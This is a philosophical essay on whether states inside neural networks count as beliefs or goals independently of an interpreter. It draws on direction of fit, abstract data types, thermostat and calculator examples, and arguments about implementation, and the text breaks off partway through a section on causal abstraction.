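# Whether Neural Network States Are Beliefs or Goals Independently of an Interpreter

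## Attitude types, network states and the question

Propositional attitudes are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. Two attitudes can be about the same thing but differ in kind, and in an artificial intelligence the difference can matter a great deal. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out that a system that believes a war has started has a piece of information, true or false, whereas a system that has the war as its goal is dangerous. He also gives the example of a system that may believe that lenders often turn away members of some demographic group, or may be trying to bring that about.

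Suppose engineers look inside a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, and find a state that is about a war. The question is what would make that state a belief rather than a goal, and whether this depends on the network itself or on the person describing it.

### Type, content and direction of fit

Reports of attitudes share a form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as "S A that P", where S is whoever has the attitude, A is the attitude and P is a sentence. In "Ana fears that it will rain", the sentence after "that" gives the content, which is the state of affairs Ana's attitude is about. The verb gives the attitude type, so replacing "fears" with "hopes" changes the type but not the content. Other types include intention and supposition, which is taking something to be true for the sake of argument. Belief also comes in degrees,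 called credences. Someone with a credence of 0.25 that it will rain today thinks there is a one-in-four chance of rain.

Chalmers argues that anyone who wants to understand an AI system needs to know both the content it represents and its attitude toward that content. A list of active concepts is not enough to give the content, because *kill* and *humans* are active both in a system that represents *kill humans* and in one that represents *don't kill humans*. Even the complete content leaves the attitude open, since a system that represents a group of people as unsuccessful may believe that they are, give it some probability, suppose it to see what would follow, or want it.

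Philosophers usually separate the belief-like types from the desire-like ones by direction of fit. A belief should match the world, whereas a desire calls for the world to match it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way the person wants it. Sobel and Copp's *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001) recounts Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. The two lists may end up with the same words on them. But if both include "butter" and the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his list, while the shopper should go back to the shelf. The difference between the lists lies in how each man uses his,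 not in the words.

Sobel and Copp tell the story to criticise the idea, and its use of "should" is a weak point because the word is about correctness. Someone with a false belief has made a mistake, unlike someone with an unsatisfied desire, but it is hard to see which numbers in a network would amount to a mistake. One can try to replace "should" with a claim about what tends to happen, which researchers could check in a network: a belief tends to disappear when perception contradicts it, and a desire tends to persist and prompt action. But both tendencies have exceptions, since people sometimes stop wanting something when they learn they cannot have it, and some religious and political convictions survive a great deal of contrary evidence. So direction of fit is a good name for the difference between a belief and a goal, but it leaves open what in a system produces the difference.

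Many philosophers and cognitive scientists take a functionalist approach, on which a state is a belief because of its causal role, meaning what typically causes it, how it affects other states and what behaviour it leads to. Roughly, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, evidence typically produces beliefs, people treat their contents as true when reasoning, and beliefs lead people to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the beliefs were true. On the same approach, a goal is a state that steers action towards making its content true.

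### What there is inside a network

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds the results, applies a fixed function and passes the output on. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. A language model is first trained to predict the next word or piece of a word. An activation vector is the list of numbers that the units hold at one point in the processing. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activation vectors change with every input.

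Researchers use two basic methods, probes and interventions, to find out what an activation vector is related to. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some feature from activation vectors, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a successful probe shows only that the vectors contain the information, which the network may not use. An intervention changes the vector during processing so that researchers can see what changes downstream. When experimenters erased the information about singular and plural, the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, which is good evidence that it had been using that information.

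A more recent experiment illustrates the reach and limits of these methods. In 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic identified a set of internal directions in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they called the J-space. Each direction corresponds to a word that the model is poised to report. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then said that the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", and named the franc as the currency before the euro, but it went on writing in Spanish.

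The researchers read out and swapped a concept, but nothing marked it as believed or supposed. The reason to call it a belief about the passage is that the model used it to answer questions and draw conclusions. However, the swap did not affect the model's writing, which is an important part of its behaviour. Someone has to decide whether a state that guides answers but not writing is used as a belief, and a better readout of the concept would not help them decide.

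Attitudes can also be active or dormant. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and philosophers call this kind of attitude dispositional. They call an attitude occurrent when it is active, as when someone is judging that France has won more medals than Australia. Chalmers proposes that a network's activations hold its occurrent attitudes and its weights hold its dispositional ones. Some evidence for the claim about weights comes from work in which researchers edited the weights in a middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so it did more than repeat one sentence. But given the opening "Rome has a tower called", it did not produce "the Eiffel Tower", so the result of the edit fell well short of an ordinary person's belief.

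The proposal is about where to look for beliefs and goals, and doesn't distinguish between them. Both can lie dormant for years or become active, so finding a state in the activations or in the weights doesn't show whether it is a belief or a goal.

### The thought log

Chalmers uses the term propositional interpretability for his programme of explaining what an AI system does in terms of its propositional attitudes, with its internal mechanisms as part of the evidence. He takes the outline from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and asked how to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from this knowledge. For a neural network, Chalmers replaces the physical facts with computational ones, including the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and adds facts about its surroundings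 where they matter.

None of this requires the network to have a mind. Chalmers allows for "generalized" attitudes, and his simplest case is a thermostat, which represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. One can ask what distinguishes the thermostat's reading from its target without taking a side in the separate dispute over whether a machine could believe or want anything in the full human sense.

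The programme aims to produce a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes in which each entry names an attitude and its content. Chalmers's short sample log for a system playing chess begins with the goal of winning the game, followed by a judgement, with credence 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. A full log may be impossible, because a system that believes p arguably also has a dispositional belief that p or q, for any q, and the list of such beliefs is endless. Chalmers suggests including only active attitudes or the most significant ones.

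Without the labels, the first line would contain only the content *I win this game*. That could be the program's goal, a forecast, or a line of play it is trying out in its search. The program would work differently in each case. If it had already judged the game won, for example, that judgment would give it no reason to look for a good move. To label the line "goal", the logging system needs a rule that maps computational facts to attitude types, and the log can be no better than that rule.

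Chalmers hopes to get such rules from psychosemantics, the part of philosophy that studies when a physical state has a given content. He grants that nobody has a complete theory, and the principles he describes are mostly about content. For example, a state represents cats because cats cause it, or because it drives behaviour directed at cats. He also offers a rough principle for desire, that a system desires something when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. This principle helps identify the attitude type, but only for someone who already knows what the system believes.

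In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) describe how researchers classify a candidate state in practice. Researchers check the state against lists of features for belief, desire and intention, and if it meets exactly one list, they give it that name. One list for belief requires that the state be accurate, cohere with the system's other states, appear across different subjects and guide output. Friedman and Duede point out that a state of mere acceptance could meet much the same criteria. Acceptance is treating something as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it, as a lawyer may do with a client's story. One could add criteria to exclude acceptance, and the list probably should be longer. But then it matters whether the longer list reflects a difference in the network or the purposes of the people who wrote it.

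The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) applies this worry to the thought log. If several incompatible sets of attitudes fit everything about a system equally well, there may be no single sequence of beliefs and desires to recover, and the log's contents will depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The argument assumes that attitudes are whatever the best interpretation assigns, and the abstract lists rejecting that assumption as one way to avoid the conclusion. The abstract also moves between underdetermination, where the evidence doesn't settle which description is true, and indeterminacy, where there is no fact to settle. These claims need separate support, because only indeterminacy would mean that even a perfect logging system had no definite attitudes to record.

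### What "depends on an interpreter" can mean

The phrase can mean that an attitude depends on what some actual observer chooses or judges. On this reading, if a researcher decides that a vector is a goal, then it is a goal, at least for her, and she can never be wrong about it. The reading also faces a circularity problem, which Ball (2022) discusses in *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*: if one person's beliefs exist only relative to another's perspective, and that perspective is itself partly made of beliefs, it is unclear where any of them come from. Few people would defend this reading explicitly, but it is easy to infer it mistakenly from the fact that researchers choose what to look for. Friedman and Duede mention work on a network that plays the board game Othello, where a probe for black and white gives very different results from a probe for "mine"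 and "yours". The choice of probe affects what the researcher finds, but it takes further argument to show that it also affects what is in the network.

Attitudes might instead depend on an ideal interpreter. *Interpretivism* (Byrne 1998) formulates this view as the claim that someone believes something if and only if an ideal interpreter with the appropriate information would be disposed to attribute that belief to them. Byrne finds the view in the work of Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. It allows actual observers to be wrong about what someone believes. It also makes attitudes much less flexible than it sounds, because, as Byrne argues, the ideal interpreter would not judge two subjects differently unless they or their surroundings differed physically. Two copies of a network in the same setting would therefore get the same verdict. If two readings are equally good, the verdict is "indeterminate"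 for both copies. So the network and its surroundings may still completely fix a type that depends on an interpreter in this sense.

In "Radical Interpretation", Lewis asks how the physical facts determine Karl's beliefs. Despite the paper's title, this question needs no interpreter, and Byrne quotes Lewis saying that he is not really asking how anyone could find out what Karl believes. Chalmers can adopt the question in this form for his programme.

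Finally, attitudes may depend on a convention about which descriptions are allowed. *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence* (Curry 2021) describes the closest idea in the philosophical literature, which it calls model-dependence. In Curry's example, George pretends to be an ethical vegetarian to impress his new boss, Nadia, and she concludes that he believes eating meat is wrong. Her model of someone with that belief includes passing up burgers even when nobody is watching. George doesn't pass them up, so Nadia is mistaken by the standard of her own model. Whether George has the belief depends on whether his dispositions fit the model, not on Nadia's judgement. Curry's models are everyday ones that vary between cultures and perhaps between individuals, and they need not be written down, but a convention among researchers would work in the same way. Once researchers had agreed which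 ways of translating activations into "belief" and "goal" were acceptable, they could be right or wrong about a given network.

Dependence on a community's conventions seems the hardest kind to dismiss. An interpreter can still be wrong, so the objection to letting observers decide does not apply. But two communities with different conventions could assign different attitude types to the same state of the same network without either misreading it. Ruling this out would require showing that something about the network favours one convention over the other.

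The Stanford Encyclopedia counts functionalists on both sides of the main dispute about what attitudes are, so functionalism does not decide the issue. Representationalism holds that having an attitude means having an internal representation that the system uses in the right way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) treats this view as covering both belief and desire. Interpretationism holds that having an attitude means being best interpreted as having it. A third proposal borrows the abstract data type from programming, where the operations that a program can apply to a piece of data define its type. On this proposal, an attitude's type comes from the operations that the network applies to a state, and its content comes from what the state represents.

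## Abstract data types and the account of attitudes built on them

The abstract data type comes from programming in the early 1970s. A computer's memory holds only numbers, and the number 65 in a memory cell may be a person's age, the code for the letter A or the address of another cell. Nothing in the cell shows which it is. In 1974 Barbara Liskov and Steve Zilles proposed defining types of data by what programs can do with them. They defined an abstract data type as a class of objects "completely characterized by the operations available on those objects", as quoted in the blog post *abstract data type* (2019).

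Liskov and her colleagues built the programming language CLU around abstract data types. The motive was practical, Liskov (1992) recalls in *A History of CLU*. If the rest of a program handles some data only through a fixed set of operations, a programmer can change how the computer stores that data without rewriting anything else.

### The stack and its laws

The standard example is a stack, in which the last item added is the first one removed. *The Design of Data Type Specifications* (Guttag, Horowitz and Musser, 1976) gives it five operations. NEWSTACK produces an empty stack. PUSH takes a stack and an item and returns the stack with that item on top. POP returns the stack without its top item, TOP returns the top item, and ISNEWSTACK tests whether a stack is empty.

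Anyone could give these names to operations that did something else, so the definition also needs laws. Two of them do most of the work. For any stack *s* and any item *i*:

POP(PUSH(*s*, *i*)) = *s*

TOP(PUSH(*s*, *i*)) = *i*

The first law is that adding an item and then removing the top one restores the original stack. The second is that the top item is always the one added last. The other laws deal mainly with the empty stack. For example, popping it leaves it empty, and asking for its top item returns UNDEFINED.

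A queue, in which the first item in is the first out, shows why the laws matter. Like a stack, it has operations that create an empty one, add an item, remove an item, return the next item due out and test for emptiness. Someone who knew only the types of each operation's inputs and outputs could not tell a queue from a stack. But adding an item to a stack makes that item the next one due out, while adding an item to a non-empty queue leaves the next one due out unchanged. Guttag and colleagues also pose a puzzle about an operation on queues named MYSTERY. Applied to an empty queue, it gives an empty queue. Applied to a queue whose last item is *i*, it puts *i* at the front, followed by the result of applying MYSTERY to the rest. A reader can work out from these laws, without help from the name, that the operation reverses the queue.

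The difference between the two types also affects what a program does. *Abstract Types Have Existential Type* (Mitchell and Plotkin, 1988) describes a program that searches a tree and keeps a store of the places it has yet to visit. With a stack as the store, the program follows one branch to its end before trying another, whereas with a queue it visits everything at one depth before going deeper. The rest of the program is the same, and the two stores might even hold the same items at a given moment.

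### Changing the storage without changing the type

The laws don't mention memory, so the programmer can choose how to store a stack. One way is to use an array (a numbered row of cells) and a counter for how many cells are in use. For a stack that holds 7 with 4 on top, the array begins 7, 4 and the counter is 2. To push 9, the program writes 9 in the third cell and raises the counter to 3. To pop it, the program lowers the counter to 2 and leaves the 9 in the third cell.

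Another way is to use a linked list, which stores each item with the address of the item below it. To push 9, the program finds a free cell anywhere in memory, writes 9 there with the address of the 4, and records that cell as the top. To pop it, the program follows the address back to the 4.

Both schemes obey the laws, although pushing 9 onto the array and popping it again doesn't return the memory to its original state, since a stray 9 remains in the third cell. The law still holds because the stray 9 doesn't affect any stack operation. TOP reads the second cell, and the next PUSH will overwrite the third. Bernot, Bidoit and Choppy (1986) describe an abstraction function that takes an array and a number and returns the stack they represent. This function gives the same stack for "7, 4 with the counter at 2" as for "7, 4, 9 with the counter at 2". So anyone checking whether some memory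 obeys the laws of a stack needs a map from memory to stacks as well as a record of the memory's contents.

John Reynolds (1974), in *Towards a Theory of Type Structure*, turned the freedom to change how data is stored into a precise principle called representation independence. Suppose two machines run the same program but store the data differently, and let R(*x*, *y*) mean that state *x* of the first machine represents the same thing as state *y* of the second. Each operation *f* on the first machine has a counterpart *g* on the second. If R(*f*(*x*), *g*(*y*)) holds whenever R(*x*, *y*) does, then a program built only from these operations will take matching inputs to matching outputs, however long it runs. Reynolds proved a theorem of this kind for a small programming language.

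The principle holds only if the programmer changes the operations along with the storage, because the array's version of POP would not work on a linked list. The program must also access the data only through the type's declared operations. If another part of the program read the array's third cell directly, it would get the stray 9, and it would behave differently after a change of storage. Mitchell and Plotkin therefore treat this restriction as an important rule.

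Reynolds later illustrated the principle with a fable, which C2 Wiki's *John Reynolds Fable On Types* retells. Two professors teach complex numbers, one defining them as *a* + *bi* and the other by a length and an angle. Someone switches their classes, but no one is confused, because both teach from the properties the two definitions share.

### From data types to attitudes

Eric Dietrich applied the idea to the mind in *Computer Thought* (1985), his doctoral dissertation at the University of Arizona. He complains that artificial intelligence researchers spoke of their programs' beliefs and desires while ignoring philosophical and psychological theories of these attitudes, and that philosophers and psychologists stated those theories in computational terms they misunderstood. The dissertation argues that what philosophers and psychologists already held about attitudes entails that attitudes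 are a kind of abstract data type. If that is right, many functionalists had accepted the account without noticing.

One can reconstruct the entailment as follows. Functionalists define belief by its causal role. In a computer, the operations that write a state cause it, and the state has its effects through the operations that read it. The laws are the regularities that link these operations. Functionalists also hold that very different materials could play the same role, just as a programmer can choose different ways to store the same data. So a causal role in a computational system is the specification of a data type.

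An attitude's content corresponds to the items in a stack. Guttag and colleagues write the type as "Stack[item]", with a slot for the kind of item, and the same laws hold for a stack of numbers and a stack of names. Similarly, the belief that a war has started and the belief that it is raining would be different items under the same operations, while the goal that a war should start would be the same item as the first belief, under different operations. On this reading, an attitude's type comes from the operations and its content from the representation. This is a reconstruction of Dietrich's thesis, not his wording.

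The laws would be the tendencies that functionalists describe, such as the tendency of evidence to produce beliefs. If the system believes both *p* and "if *p* then *q*", inference can add the belief that *q*. A goal that *p* starts a search for actions that would make *p* true, and the search ends once the system believes *p*. The same inference doesn't hold for goals. Someone who wants a tooth out, and believes that if it comes out it will hurt, need not want the pain.

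Jerry Fodor had put forward a similar view in *The Language of Thought*. In what became the best-known formula of representationalism, having an attitude is "being in some computational relation to an internal representation" (quoted in Klempner 1997, *A Defense of Intentional Realism*). Philosophers often picture the relation as a box. To believe that snow is white is to have an inner sentence with that meaning in the belief box, and to want snow to be white is to have the same sentence in the desire box. Klempner notes that being in the belief box is supposed to be a computational property and not a physical one, although the picture suggests a place in the brain. An inner sentence is in the box if the system processes it the way it processes beliefs, which makes the belief box a data type.

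Fodor's account is stricter than the data-type account because it requires representations to be sentences in an inner code. He argues that thoughts are made of reusable parts, which is why anyone who can believe that John loves Mary can also believe that Mary loves John. The data-type account allows the representation to be a sentence, a map or a list of numbers, as long as the operations obey the laws. This makes it easier to apply to a neural network, which contains no obvious sentences.

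Klempner rejects Fodor's hypothesis, but notes that it would imply that beliefs have locations in the brain. A scientist with a good enough scanner could point to a piece of someone's brain and truthfully say, "That's his belief that snow is white". Klempner grants that it would be odd to keep calling the piece a belief once it was in a jar of formaldehyde, although people do call a heart a heart long after it has stopped pumping. The data-type account explains why it would be odd. If someone copied an activation vector from a network into a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet would have all of the vector's numbers, but no operation that uses them as a belief or a goal.

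### A thermostat with two registers

Chalmers's thermostat is simple enough to test the account on. In a version with two registers, which are memory cells that hold one number each, a sensor writes the room temperature into register A and a dial sets register B. The heater runs whenever B is greater than A, so it is on when A = 60 and B = 70. On the data-type account, A then holds the belief that the room is at 60 degrees, and B holds the goal that it should be at 70.

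The thermostat can be rewired without changing the numbers in its registers, so that the sensor writes into B, the dial sets A, and the heater runs whenever A is greater than B. Register B now holds the belief that the room is at 70 degrees, and A holds the goal that it should be at 60. The heater is off because 60 is not greater than 70.

| Thermostat | A | B | Sensor writes | Heater runs when | Heater |
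|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 70 | A | B > A | on |
| Rewired, same numbers | 60 | 70 | B | A > B | off |
| Rewired, numbers exchanged | 70 | 60 | B | A > B | on |

If the room was at 60 degrees all along, the rewired thermostat starts with a false belief. The sensor soon corrects it by writing 60 into B, and the heater stays off because the room is already at the new target.

Reynolds's condition shows that the rewiring changes more than how the data are stored, which is all that changes when a programmer replaces an array with a linked list. Let R match each state of the original thermostat with the state of the rewired one that has the two numbers exchanged. The operations preserve this match. If the sensor reads 65, it writes 65 into A on the original and into B on the rewired one, so the states still match. Setting the dial also preserves the match, and the two heater rules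 always agree on matching states. The thermostat in the bottom row of the table therefore has the same belief and goal as the original, stored in different registers, and will always heat the room at the same times. The one in the middle row matches an original thermostat with A = 70 and B = 60, which believes that the room is at 70 and aims at 60. Its attitudes therefore differ from those of the original in the table, even though its registers hold the same numbers.

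### What breaks the symmetry

Some machines provide no basis for assigning the labels "belief" and "goal", although the thermostat makes this look easy. Suppose that a machine has the same two registers, A and B, but only one operation, which moves each number one degree towards the other. It turns 60 and 70 into 61 and 69. This description remains true if the letters A and B are exchanged, so any argument that A is the belief and B the goal would prove the opposite just as well. Further observation wouldn't help, because the machine has no other operation. An interpreter could still call one of the registers a goal, but nothing about the machine would support her choice over the opposite one.

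Connecting a sensor to register A breaks its symmetry with register B. Each reading sets A to the room temperature, whatever A held before, and leaves B unchanged. This law would be false of the machine if the letters A and B were swapped. Suppose A holds 60 and B holds 70. With the sensor connected, the ways of making the registers match also differ. Writing 70 into A would be a kind of wishful thinking, and the next reading would undo it. Writing 60 into B would last, and would amount to giving up the goal. Heating the room would change the temperature that A is about, and the next reading would update A to match.

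The heater's rule treats the registers differently too, but the rule alone doesn't determine which register holds the temperature and which holds the target. A device that runs when B is greater than A could be a heater with the temperature in A and the target in B, or an air conditioner with the temperature in B and the target in A. Telling which it is requires knowing what the device does to the room and which register the sensor writes to.

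The dial also writes a register from outside, and B follows the dial's position as reliably as A follows the temperature. In a way, B is a belief about the dial, since the machine could use it to report the dial's position. But nothing that writes B checks whether the *room* is at 70 degrees, and the heater works to bring the room to that temperature. The 70 in B functions as a belief with the content *the dial is at 70* and as a goal with the content *the room is at 70*. A thought log could list both without contradiction. We can't say whether B is a belief or a goal without specifying the content, so "written from outside" was too crude a law for belief. A better law is that whatever writes the state responds to whether its content is true.

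With a third register, C, two interpretations can remain tied even when a sensor is present. Suppose the factory sets C = 3 and the heater runs whenever B is greater than A − C. With A = 71 and B = 70, the heater is on, because 70 is greater than 68. C could be a belief that the sensor reads three degrees too high, so that the room is really at 68. But the rule is equivalent to "the heater runs whenever B + C is greater than A", so C could instead add three degrees to the target, making the machine aim at a sensor reading of 73. The heater comes on at the same times under either description. If the thermostat had a screen that showed A − C as the room temperature, this would be a reason to treat C as a correction to the reading. Without such a screen, the answer may depend on whether the circuit subtracts C from the reading or adds it to the target, and on whether steps inside the circuit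 count as operations.

### Whether content separates from type

On this account, a state's content and its type have different sources, but the thermostat makes that division harder to defend. The 60 in A represents sixty degrees because the sensor writes it when the room is at that temperature, which is also a large part of why A holds a belief. The 70 in B isn't written by a sensor, but represents a room temperature because the machine compares it with A and stops heating when the room gets there. That same use makes it a goal. Any theory that derives content from a state's causes or from the behaviour it drives, like the principles about cats that Chalmers describes, will rely on some of the same operations that fix the type.

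Content and type are distinct even though they share a source. Turning the dial changes the goal's content but leaves it a goal. The rewiring swapped the types, but both numbers still represented the same temperatures. A different rewiring, such as connecting a humidity sensor to B, could change both content and type at once.

Programming theory has a more exact test of whether an operation depends on what it operates on. Wadler's *Theorems for Free* considers functions that work on lists of any type of item. Reversing a list is such a function, and the result is the same whether one replaces each item before or after reversing. A function that keeps only the odd numbers in a list has to inspect the items, so the order can matter. With the list 1, 2, 3, keeping the odd numbers and then adding one to each gives 2, 4, whereas adding one to each and then keeping the odd numbers gives 3.

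The operations of a stack pass this test. Storing a belief and recalling it later might pass as well. Inference passes only in part, since the step from "*p* and *q*" to "*p*" works for any *p* and *q* but has to recognise the "and". Perception and action fail badly. Checking a belief about temperature takes a thermometer, checking a belief about a shopping basket means looking into it, and the steps towards a goal depend on the goal. But perception and action are also the operations that best distinguish beliefs from goals. Looking into a basket and reading a thermometer are two cases of one belief-writing operation because each tends to write a content when that content is true. So the definition of the type mentions content, and an investigator can't finish classifying the operations before considering content.

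A label in a state's content can mark the state as a goal only if the system's operations give the label that effect. Some would put the whole difference between believing and wanting into content, so that wanting a war would be representing a war as good. The thermostat could imitate this by storing the entries "target: 70" and "reading: 60" in any register. The word "target" is itself a pattern in memory, and it marks a goal only if the machine heats the room because of entries that contain it. If the machine ignored the word, or treated it as the name of a sensor, the entry would not be a goal.

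### An interface that nobody declared

A programmer who defines an abstract data type writes down its interface, the list of operations that other parts of the program may use. Liskov also insists on a specification, separate from the code, that describes what the type should do. She argues that code isn't a good enough description because it doesn't distinguish what is required from how the code happens to do it. A trained network has weights, which resemble code in this respect, but it has no specification, and nobody lists which operations apply to which activation vectors.

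Mitchell and Plotkin make the programmer write the intended type into the program, because the same code can have several types. For example, a function might turn one whole number into another by adding one. The programmer can hide both the input and the result, so that the function advances a counter whose value nobody outside can see. She can hide only the result, so that the function makes hidden values out of ordinary numbers, or only the input, so that it reads hidden values. Hiding neither gives a fourth type, and the code is the same for all four.

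Declarations can also bar programs from using certain operations. Guttag and colleagues define a search tree, a structure that keeps its entries in alphabetical order, and bar programs from using the operation that joins any two trees because the order could not then be guaranteed. A similar law for attitudes might be that goals never write beliefs directly. The two-register thermostat satisfies this law because no wire runs from B to A. A network has no such ban, so the law may hold only most of the time. The network's states could still be beliefs or goals, since people have beliefs even though they are prone to wishful thinking.

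Someone who accepts the data-type account can reply that a declaration only describes the operations, which happen with or without it. Liskov used to teach abstract data types in PL/I, an older language that lets any part of a program access the storage directly, without using the operations, so the types depended on what the programs did. Similarly, we can see what the thermostat's sensor does without a declaration.

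This answers the objection only if one can pick out the operations without an interpreter's help. That is easy for the thermostat because its sensor, dial and heater are separate parts. In a layer of a network, the same weights act on everything that the activation vector represents, and no component is dedicated to writing beliefs. Even for ordinary data types, Guttag and colleagues describe their choice of operations as somewhat arbitrary. Their circular list, for instance, has five operations that exactly match those of a stack, plus one that rotates the list and one that joins two lists. An investigator who left out the last two would call it a stack, and every test she ran with the other five would support her. For a designer, the choice of operations is a matter of convenience, but for someone trying to identify attitude types in a network, it can determine the answer. Dietrich himself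 later argued in *Computationalism* (1990) that explaining a system as computing something always involves interpreting its states.

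## What settles which operations a network applies

If the operations a network applies to a state determine the state's type, the type can be no more definite than the operations. Dietrich argues in *Semantics and the Computational Paradigm in Cognitive Psychology* (1989) that nobody can identify these operations without interpretation. An observer sees only a series of physical states. To explain the series as the computation of some function, such as addition, she breaks the function into simpler ones that she already understands. She also needs an interpretation function, which matches the machine's physical states to the inputs and outputs of the simpler functions. If the physical states follow one another as those inputs and outputs do, she has explained what the machine computes and how.

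An observer also needs an interpretation to identify faults. Suppose a telephone receiver produced the sound "goodbye" whenever it received the signal for "hello". This would be a physical regularity like any other, and only someone who took the signal and the sound to stand for words could call it an error.

### A calculator and its stack

Dietrich imagines an investigator who has a calculator of unknown design and tries pressing the keys in different orders.

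| Keys pressed | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | no sum, only the last 2 |
| 2 2 + | 4 |
| 1 2 3 4 + | 7 |
| 1 2 + 3 4 + | 3, then 7 |
| 1 2 + 3 + 4 + | 10 |

The investigator concludes that the plus sign must come after the two numbers, and that the calculator can use the result of one sum in the next. To explain this, she supposes the calculator keeps its numbers in a stack. A number key pushes a number, and the plus key pops the top two numbers, adds them and pushes the sum. In the last row, the calculator pushes 1 and 2 and replaces them with 3. It then pushes another 3, replaces both 3s with 6, pushes 4, and ends with 10.

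These results don't yet prove that there is a stack. A calculator with only two slots, which drops the older number when a third arrives, would give every result in the table. We could test this by pressing plus again after "1 2 3 4 +". A stack would give 9, because it still has the 2 underneath the 7, whereas a two-slot calculator would have nothing left to add to the 7. That further test would settle which of the two designs the calculator has.

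Dietrich also admits that the explanation depends on the explainer's goals. The investigator assumed that the calculator adds because people in her culture use calculators for that. She could have decided that the interesting function was one where "2 + 2" gives nothing. People who had never learned addition and found the calculator in a desert would explain it differently. Dietrich doesn't think this makes the explanation unscientific, since physicists could also choose to describe the planets as circling the earth on epicycles.

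This admission matters less for attitude types than it may seem to. The calculator both ignores "2 + 2" and answers "2 2 +", so people interested in different functions don't contradict each other. The data-type account would have a problem if two investigators asked the same question about the same state, made no mistakes, and one answered "belief" while the other answered "goal".

Dietrich qualifies his own emphasis on the interpreter with an example. Suppose a computer running the programming language Lisp has to evaluate the expression (+ x 1). It can't add 1 to a letter, so it looks up the value of x, finds the expression 6, and returns 7. Dietrich concludes that the machine itself treats x as having a meaning. For the machine, x means the expression 6, while for a programmer it usually means the number six. The look-up happens whether or not anyone is watching, so it is the sort of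 operation that the data-type account needs. But it doesn't establish whether the 6 stands for a temperature or a number of apples. Dietrich also starts by describing the machine as running Lisp, and some philosophers deny that such a description is ever a fact about the machine.

### Walls, rocks and automata with parts

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. He reasoned that some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. By the same reasoning, a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

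Hilary Putnam had given a more detailed argument in 1988, and *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) sets it out step by step. An automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. The one in this example alternates between states A and B, and the argument compares it with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. *s*₁ covers all the states the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ those in the second, and so on up to *s*₇. If A is defined as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" and B as "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input. If this were enough to run a program, and programs could have beliefs, rocks would have them too.

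Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched the automaton to only one history of the rock. To implement the automaton, the rock must go to state B whenever it is in state A, however it got there. But if someone had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have done something else. The match must also cover rules the automaton didn't use on that occasion. If one of these rules leads from C to D, the rock needs physical states corresponding to C that would lead to states corresponding to D.

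Chalmers then shows that it is easy to meet the demand that an object would also have made the right transitions from other states. Suppose the object contains a clock, which reliably steps through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a separate run of the clock. One can match the first setting to the automaton's actual run, and further settings to runs from any of its states that haven't yet appeared. Every "if it were in this state, it would go to that one" then comes out true. So what would have happened matters, but this demand rules out very little when the automaton's states have no parts.

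His solution was to use automata whose states have several components. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) summarise the requirement in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, the physical system must have suitable parts, and those parts must affect one another as the automaton's components do. The thermostat with two registers shows why this is harder to satisfy trivially. The temperature reading must be able to change without the target changing, and the heater must respond to both. A clock can't meet these conditions because its single ticking state can't serve as both registers.

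This answers the objection about rocks, but a system with many parts may still satisfy the requirement in several ways. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow one system to implement different complex automata at the same time. Searle had already granted that a tighter definition of computation could probably avoid the result that walls run WordStar. He thought the main problem would remain, because there are no 0s and 1s in physics until someone assigns them.

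Ma and Kanai (2026) give a good reply to Searle in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. They are writing about consciousness, but their example applies to any computation. Calling a certain voltage in a transistor "1" is a convention, but the device and its inputs determine whether that voltage opens a gate and changes what the rest of the circuit does. Similarly, labeling a thermostat's register "belief" or "goal" doesn't make the sensor write to it.

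The reply works best when the parts are easy to identify, as in a transistor, which engineers build with separate terminals. In a trained network, information about one thing is usually spread over many units, and each unit carries information about many things, so a researcher has to choose which combinations of units to treat as variables before studying how they affect one another.

### Causal abstraction and its test

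Causal abstraction is a way to make precise the claim that a network runs an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues explain it with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs show the same relation. The correct answer is "yes" for two squares followed by two smiling faces, because the objects within each pair match, and "no" for two squares followed by a smiling face and a frowning face.

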